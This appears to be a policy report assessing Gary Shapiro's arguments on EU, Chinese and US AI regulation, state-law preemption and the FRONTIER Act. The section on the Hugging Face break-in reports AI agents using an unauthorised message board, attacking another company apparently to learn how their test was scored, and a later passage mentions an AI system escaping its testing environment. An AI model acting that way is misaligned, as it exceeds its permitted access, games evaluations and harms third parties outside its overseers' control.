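Several of these explanations also involve regulation, such as bankruptcy codes and conflicting national rules. Shapiro may therefore be right that European law hampers companies but wrong about which laws do the most damage. GDPR and the AI Act were partly meant to give companies one set of rules instead of 27. In that respect they resemble the national rulebook he wants from Congress, although they are much stricter.

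Draghi also gives Shapiro some support. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators of digital networks, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. Finger, writing in the journal Intereconomics, says the act made it harder for European businesses to compete. By his comparison, the top ten AI companies in the United States have about 19 times the market value of the top ten in Europe.

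The EU has since given companies more time to comply with parts of the AI Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026. They moved the start of the high-risk duties from that August to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidance before they had to comply. "Regulate first" is therefore a fair description of how the EU set the original deadlines, before companies had what they needed to meet them.

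The retreat is limited. The amendments added new prohibited practices, and AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the law keeps its basic approach. Because of the delay, no company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so those duties can have affected investment only through the expectation of future costs. Solove calls the hope that deregulation will produce a European AI industry "magical thinking".

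### CTA's innovation scorecard

In January 2023 CTA gave the EU its highest rating, "Innovation Champion". According to the European Office of Cyprus, Shapiro presented the award to the EU's representative at CES. By then GDPR had been in effect for more than four years, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Shapiro cited the rating in his 2024 column as evidence that Europe had ideas even if it lacked large companies.

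The method fits poorly with his argument. The Consumer Technology Association's *2023 International Innovation Scorecard* (2023) gave a country an A for AI if it had a national strategy for developing the technology commercially and held public consultations. The grade did not depend on how many rules the country imposed. China's central strategy, which Shapiro later presented as a threat, is the kind of plan that earned credit.

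The EU lost its Champion status two years later. The Consumer Technology Association's *2025 CTA Global Innovation Scorecard* (2025) put it in the second tier with 2.726 points, just behind Austria, the lowest-scoring Champion, with 2.765. CTA attributed the loss to EU restrictions on social media platforms and on where companies route and store data. But a country could earn an A for friendliness to digital platforms only if it did not single out very large ones for special regulation. The EU does single them out, so it lost marks by definition, and its lower score is not evidence that these rules reduce innovation. The 2025 edition has no AI category.

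In his introduction, Shapiro admits that the criteria reflect an American viewpoint. The United States came second, behind Singapore. China scored 1.875, close to Colombia's score, and was placed in the third of four tiers. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. The scorecard mostly measures whether a country has policies and conditions that CTA approves of, and these are evidently a poor guide to who can build advanced AI.

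Europe does better in other rankings. Davies (2025), in *This is the most innovative country in the world*, reported that six of the top ten countries in a United Nations index were European, with Switzerland first. Two of the six, Switzerland and Britain, are outside the EU. China entered the top ten for the first time, replacing Germany. The index also measures much more than large technology companies, which Europe still lacks.

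### China

Shapiro has described China as a serious rival since at least 2018, when he told the House that China planned to build a $150 billion AI industry by 2030 and a $2 billion research park in Beijing. The $150 billion was a target for the industry's size, not a promise of government spending. He said the United States was ahead but that its position was "not guaranteed".

In *Tech's Role in Driving Innovation*, a September 2024 column for The Media Institute, Shapiro granted that China had more people and more engineers, but he thought American diversity, flexibility and free speech would prevail. By November he was more worried. He told GamesBeat that generative AI was one area where China had "definite advantages over the free market system", because it cared little about privacy and treated the technology as a strategic priority. In June 2025 he signed a letter from the Consumer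 Technology Association (2025) to Senate leaders, which warned of China's "unified national investment and a centralized AI strategy" as a reason to block state AI laws.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that America leads because companies need no permission. In 2023 Shapiro told the senators that China's regulation "imposes significant obligations" on AI companies and users. Since August that year, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within political limits, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. This is much closer to asking permission than anything in American law. If such rules determined who leads, China should have fallen far behind, as Europe has.

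China has stayed close to the United States in AI. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked a public leaderboard on which users choose between two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. Users' preferences are a weak measure of how well models do difficult technical work, so this probably understated the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones remain some months behind. China and Europe both regulate AI heavily, yet only China has stayed this close, so regulation alone cannot determine how well a country competes.

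Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) offers the best reply to this in support of Shapiro. It concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" but says that Chinese companies at least follow one national framework. A company can plan around a strict rule if it is the same everywhere. China also aims many of its rules at political content, which may burden engineers less than having to document every risk. Chinese companies might also have done even better with fewer rules.

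This is partly right, but it changes the argument. If uniformity helps China, the lesson for America is to have one set of rules, which could be strict. The AI Act is uniform too, so uniformity doesn't explain why China has done so much better than Europe.

China's AI development also depends on local governments and private companies, not just the central government. Wu (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, analyzes the race as an interplay of central, local and market power. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own AI regulations in 2022, mostly to promote the industry. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund that paid for its early research. Shapiro could fairly cite it as an example of entrepreneurs outperforming planners, although the company is Chinese.

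America has other advantages that could explain its lead. According to the Stanford report, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Chinese figure omits much state spending. Chinese companies also have trouble getting the most advanced chips because, since October 2022, Washington has required American companies to get a license before selling them to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that this restriction, not money, was his company's main problem. If he is right, part of the American lead comes from regulation of American companies.

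## The campaign against state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium was more favorable to companies than CTA's 2023 framework, because it would have blocked state laws without imposing federal duties in return. In a letter of June 24 (CTA, 2025), Shapiro asked Senate leaders to keep the moratorium.

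Shapiro wrote that state and local legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that year, many of them contradictory. He expected the cost of following such laws to fall hardest on startups, some of which would give up before they had a product. He also argued that the states would lose little, because they could still forbid deception, discrimination or unsafe products as long as their laws were technology-neutral.

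A week later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators had been negotiating a five-year version, and when that deal collapsed its supporters voted with everyone else. Congress later declined to put a similar provision in its annual defense bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Bills, laws and costs

Shapiro's June letter gave the number of state AI bills but not how many had become law. In October he conceded that not all the bills had passed, and in December he said that over 100 had. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade body that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enacted laws, or about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

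He also called the bills "conflicting", which is harder to defend. Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and many state AI laws cover unrelated subjects, such as sexual deepfakes, software that sets rents, and spam calls. A company that makes smart thermostats probably doesn't have to worry about any of these.

The rules on automated decisions that take effect in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027 would be a better example for Shapiro. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". An employer with staff in both will have to work out separately for each state whether the rules cover its hiring software, and a lawyer may charge a small company nearly as much as a large one for the answer. This makes Shapiro's point about startups plausible, but California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, which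 leaves out many small ones.

He gave the senators no estimate of compliance costs. CCIA has calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The calculation depends on CCIA's own assumptions and does not estimate how much a startup would save.

Shapiro's second argument fits poorly with the first. In October he quoted President Trump's warning that among fifty sets of state laws "the most restrictive one will be the one that rules". If that is true, companies build their products to a single standard, and the problem is that it is strict. Some costs, such as filings and notices, do multiply by state, so both arguments may be partly right, but a strict federal law would address only the first problem.

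### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Shapiro's precedent for the moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which he counted among the "strategic safeguards that let the internet grow". The act barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. States could still apply their usual sales taxes to online purchases.

The rule about lamps resembles Shapiro's idea of a technology-neutral law, so the comparison has some merit. But the act left states free to regulate the internet in other ways. California began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2003 and required commercial websites to post privacy policies a year later, and the American internet industry kept growing. The first version of the act also lasted only three years, although Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. Section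 230 would have been a closer precedent for overriding state regulation, since it blocks inconsistent state laws.

### Colorado

In his Washington Examiner column of October 12, 2025, Shapiro wrote that Colorado would soon require large AI platforms "to test for every possible harmful use". He asked readers to imagine telephone companies facing such a standard.

The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was much narrower than that. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes as tools that make consequential decisions or are a "substantial factor" in them. These decisions include who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Companies that built or used these tools had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The law also required annual impact assessments, according to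 ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

A bank that used software to score loan applicants would have had to assess each year whether the software was unfair to groups such as older people, but not whether a criminal could use it to write a computer virus. A telephone company is also a poor comparison because, unlike a lender, it doesn't decide who may borrow money. Lenders have had to obey federal laws against discrimination since the 1970s. The law excused many AI users with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments, though this did not help startups that were building the software.

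Shapiro was right that legislators had delayed Colorado's law by five months. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the date moved from February 2026 to June 30. He was also right that the state's politicians had doubts. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and signed its repeal two years later.

The repeal followed a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block the act, mainly on free speech grounds. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. Alston & Bird reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the act until the state had finished its rules or amended the law. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it.

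| | Shapiro's description | The 2024 law | The 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Large AI platforms | Builders and users of high-risk systems | Builders and users of tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions |
| Harm to prevent | Every possible harmful use | Known or foreseeable discrimination | No general duty of care |
| Main duties | Testing | Reasonable care, risk programs, annual assessments | Notices, records, consumer rights |
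| Start | "Soon" | Never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Weiser's department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The request seems reasonable, since the department published its interim draft less than three months before the law takes effect.

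Colorado's experience supports both sides. Its legislators wrote a law they could not make work, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect. But the state replaced the law before it applied to anyone, without Congress having to override it. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the legislators and how much to the lawsuit.

### The attorneys general

In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders through NAAG, their national association, to oppose any federal moratorium on state AI laws. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from states such as Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. They argued that states respond quickly to new dangers and had already passed laws against several. They were particularly worried about scams and about chatbots that behave harmfully toward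 children and the elderly.

Shapiro answered some of this in June by pointing out that technology-neutral laws would survive. Cloning a grandson's voice to ask for bail money is fraud, whatever software the caller uses. A ban on sexual deepfakes could also apply to any faked sexual image, including one made by hand.

The answer works less well for one kind of law on the attorneys general's list, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A technology-neutral version would make little sense. Discrimination law has a related gap. It protects a job applicant if a program rejects her because of her age, but she is unlikely to sue if she never learns that a program was involved.

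The attorneys general's point about speed seems right, though they have an interest in keeping laws they enforce, much as CTA has an interest in removing them. Shapiro wanted the moratorium partly to give Congress time to act, and Congress has been slow. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly.

### The executive order

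On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

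In a CTA (2025) statement the same day, Shapiro said the order "gives American innovators the breathing room to build boldly and responsibly". It gave them less room than he suggested. Ropes & Gray explain that an executive order can't preempt state law by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorized, so companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down. The government's lawyers would also have difficulty arguing that state laws conflict with federal AI law, since by the order's own account no national standard exists. And they would need to show more than a state law's effect on companies elsewhere, which the Supreme Court has held does not by itself make the law unconstitutional.

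The administration's lawsuits may still matter, since Colorado agreed to delay enforcing its law although it had not lost in court. But an executive order is a weak basis for the certainty Shapiro wants, because the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI soon after returning to office.

### Tariffs

Shapiro disagrees with the administration on trade. In the April 2025 interview reported in Bluey's *Trump, Tariffs, and Tech* (2025), he praised Trump for rolling back regulation and described the Biden years as "four years of hell", but he criticized the tariffs. "Tariffs are taxes," he said, and the people who buy the products pay them. Fortune's *Gary Shapiro*, a page that collects his columns, includes two from that spring against the tariffs. According to the headline of one, even Trump's allies feared a recession.

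He repeated the criticism in January 2026 from the stage at CES, where the audience applauded. "I'll be the bad guy," he said, according to TWICE's *CES 2026*, before naming "trade restrictions and shifting tariffs" as policies that were not working. He thought government should set big goals and clear guardrails and leave the rest to innovators and consumers. Opposing tariffs suits CTA's members, who import a great deal. It also fits his general view of government, and he took a risk by doing it while asking the same administration for help with state laws. But he left tariffs out of his October column praising Trump's AI policy.

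The tariffs also weaken his case for a national rulebook a little, because uniform rules don't help a company plan if the government keeps changing them. The tariffs are federal and apply equally in all fifty states, yet Shapiro complained at CES of "confusion and uncertainty".

### A request for temporary preemption

On January 28, 2026, Shapiro and the heads of several dozen other groups, most of them conservative or free-market, signed Americans for Prosperity's letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The letter asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws for "a limited period" while it worked on a national framework, and stressed that existing laws would continue to apply.

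This request was more modest than the one in June, at least on paper. The signatories did not say which laws they meant or how long the period should last, and the ten-year moratorium had been temporary too. Nor had Shapiro given up on a permanent arrangement, since two weeks earlier Fabrizio and Shapiro (2026) had urged Congress to "enshrine the national framework". But a limit of two or three years would make a real difference, because companies would have a reason to help Congress finish a law before states could resume enforcement.

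The signatories also complained that a few states could set standards for the whole country, which "undermines democratic accountability". This is perhaps the best argument in the letter. A software company in Ohio may have to redesign its product for California, where its owners cannot vote. But exporters to any large market face the same problem, and the company can often offer a different version for California.

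The White House published its own outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March, and Shapiro praised it in his April column. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and in return placed duties on the largest developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the bill would have overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

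Kinsey Fabrizio, by then CTA's chief executive, welcomed the draft in a statement (CTA, 2026). She said it "helps advance the conversation" and repeated the aim of avoiding a patchwork, but did not endorse its terms. CTA had recently honored Obernolte as a "Digital Patriot" at an event. TWICE reported that Shapiro called the United States the best place in the world to build a business at the same event. Shapiro wrote in his farewell letter (*Tribute to Gary Shapiro*) that he would help CTA at least into 2027 and planned to keep writing and speaking.

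### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

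This is a difficult case for permissionless innovation because the harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer for the test and had not agreed to the risk. In 2023, Shapiro had asked senators to ignore theoretical scenarios, and an AI system attacking another company on its own was still theoretical then. Precautionary rules that applied only to product releases might also have failed, since the agents did the damage during testing. A useful rule would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories.

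Shapiro could reply that the courts can deal with it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. If the state wins, that will be some evidence that lawsuits can discipline AI companies after harm occurs. But that discipline would come from a state, and CTA's framework left room for a broad safe harbor that might have blocked the claim.

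By September the heads of several leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, were asking for more government oversight. Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported his view that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". The companies were not entirely consistent. *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* (Yildirim, 2026) described executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia helping the administration argue against strict regulation at a G20 meeting two weeks before, but Altman said there that he wanted enough constraints to avoid catastrophic risks.

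Shapiro's June 2025 letter contains a reason to distrust such requests. He wrote that a mass of regulation protects "entrenched power", and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Whether this argument applies here depends on whom the rules cover.

### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would barely affect small companies because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is extremely expensive. These developers would have to publish their plans for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican,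 said an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. She argued that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

The July version would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on those subjects. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the state laws would lose effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. Congress could meet this objection by keeping the state laws in force until the auditors are ready.

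In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 19 Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. If the federal law gave a developer thirty days to report an accident, for example, a state could still demand a report within ten. In 2023 Shapiro had asked Congress for a privacy law that would prevent states from setting stricter rules. A floor would still help companies somewhat, because states with no law of their own would share one set of rules, but companies would have to keep track of the laws in other states.

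Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trahan has not released the full text of her revision, and if the present Congress doesn't pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Even the July version would have done little for most of the startups in Shapiro's letters, because they don't train models on that scale, and most of the state laws more likely to affect them, such as those on hiring software and chatbots, would have remained.
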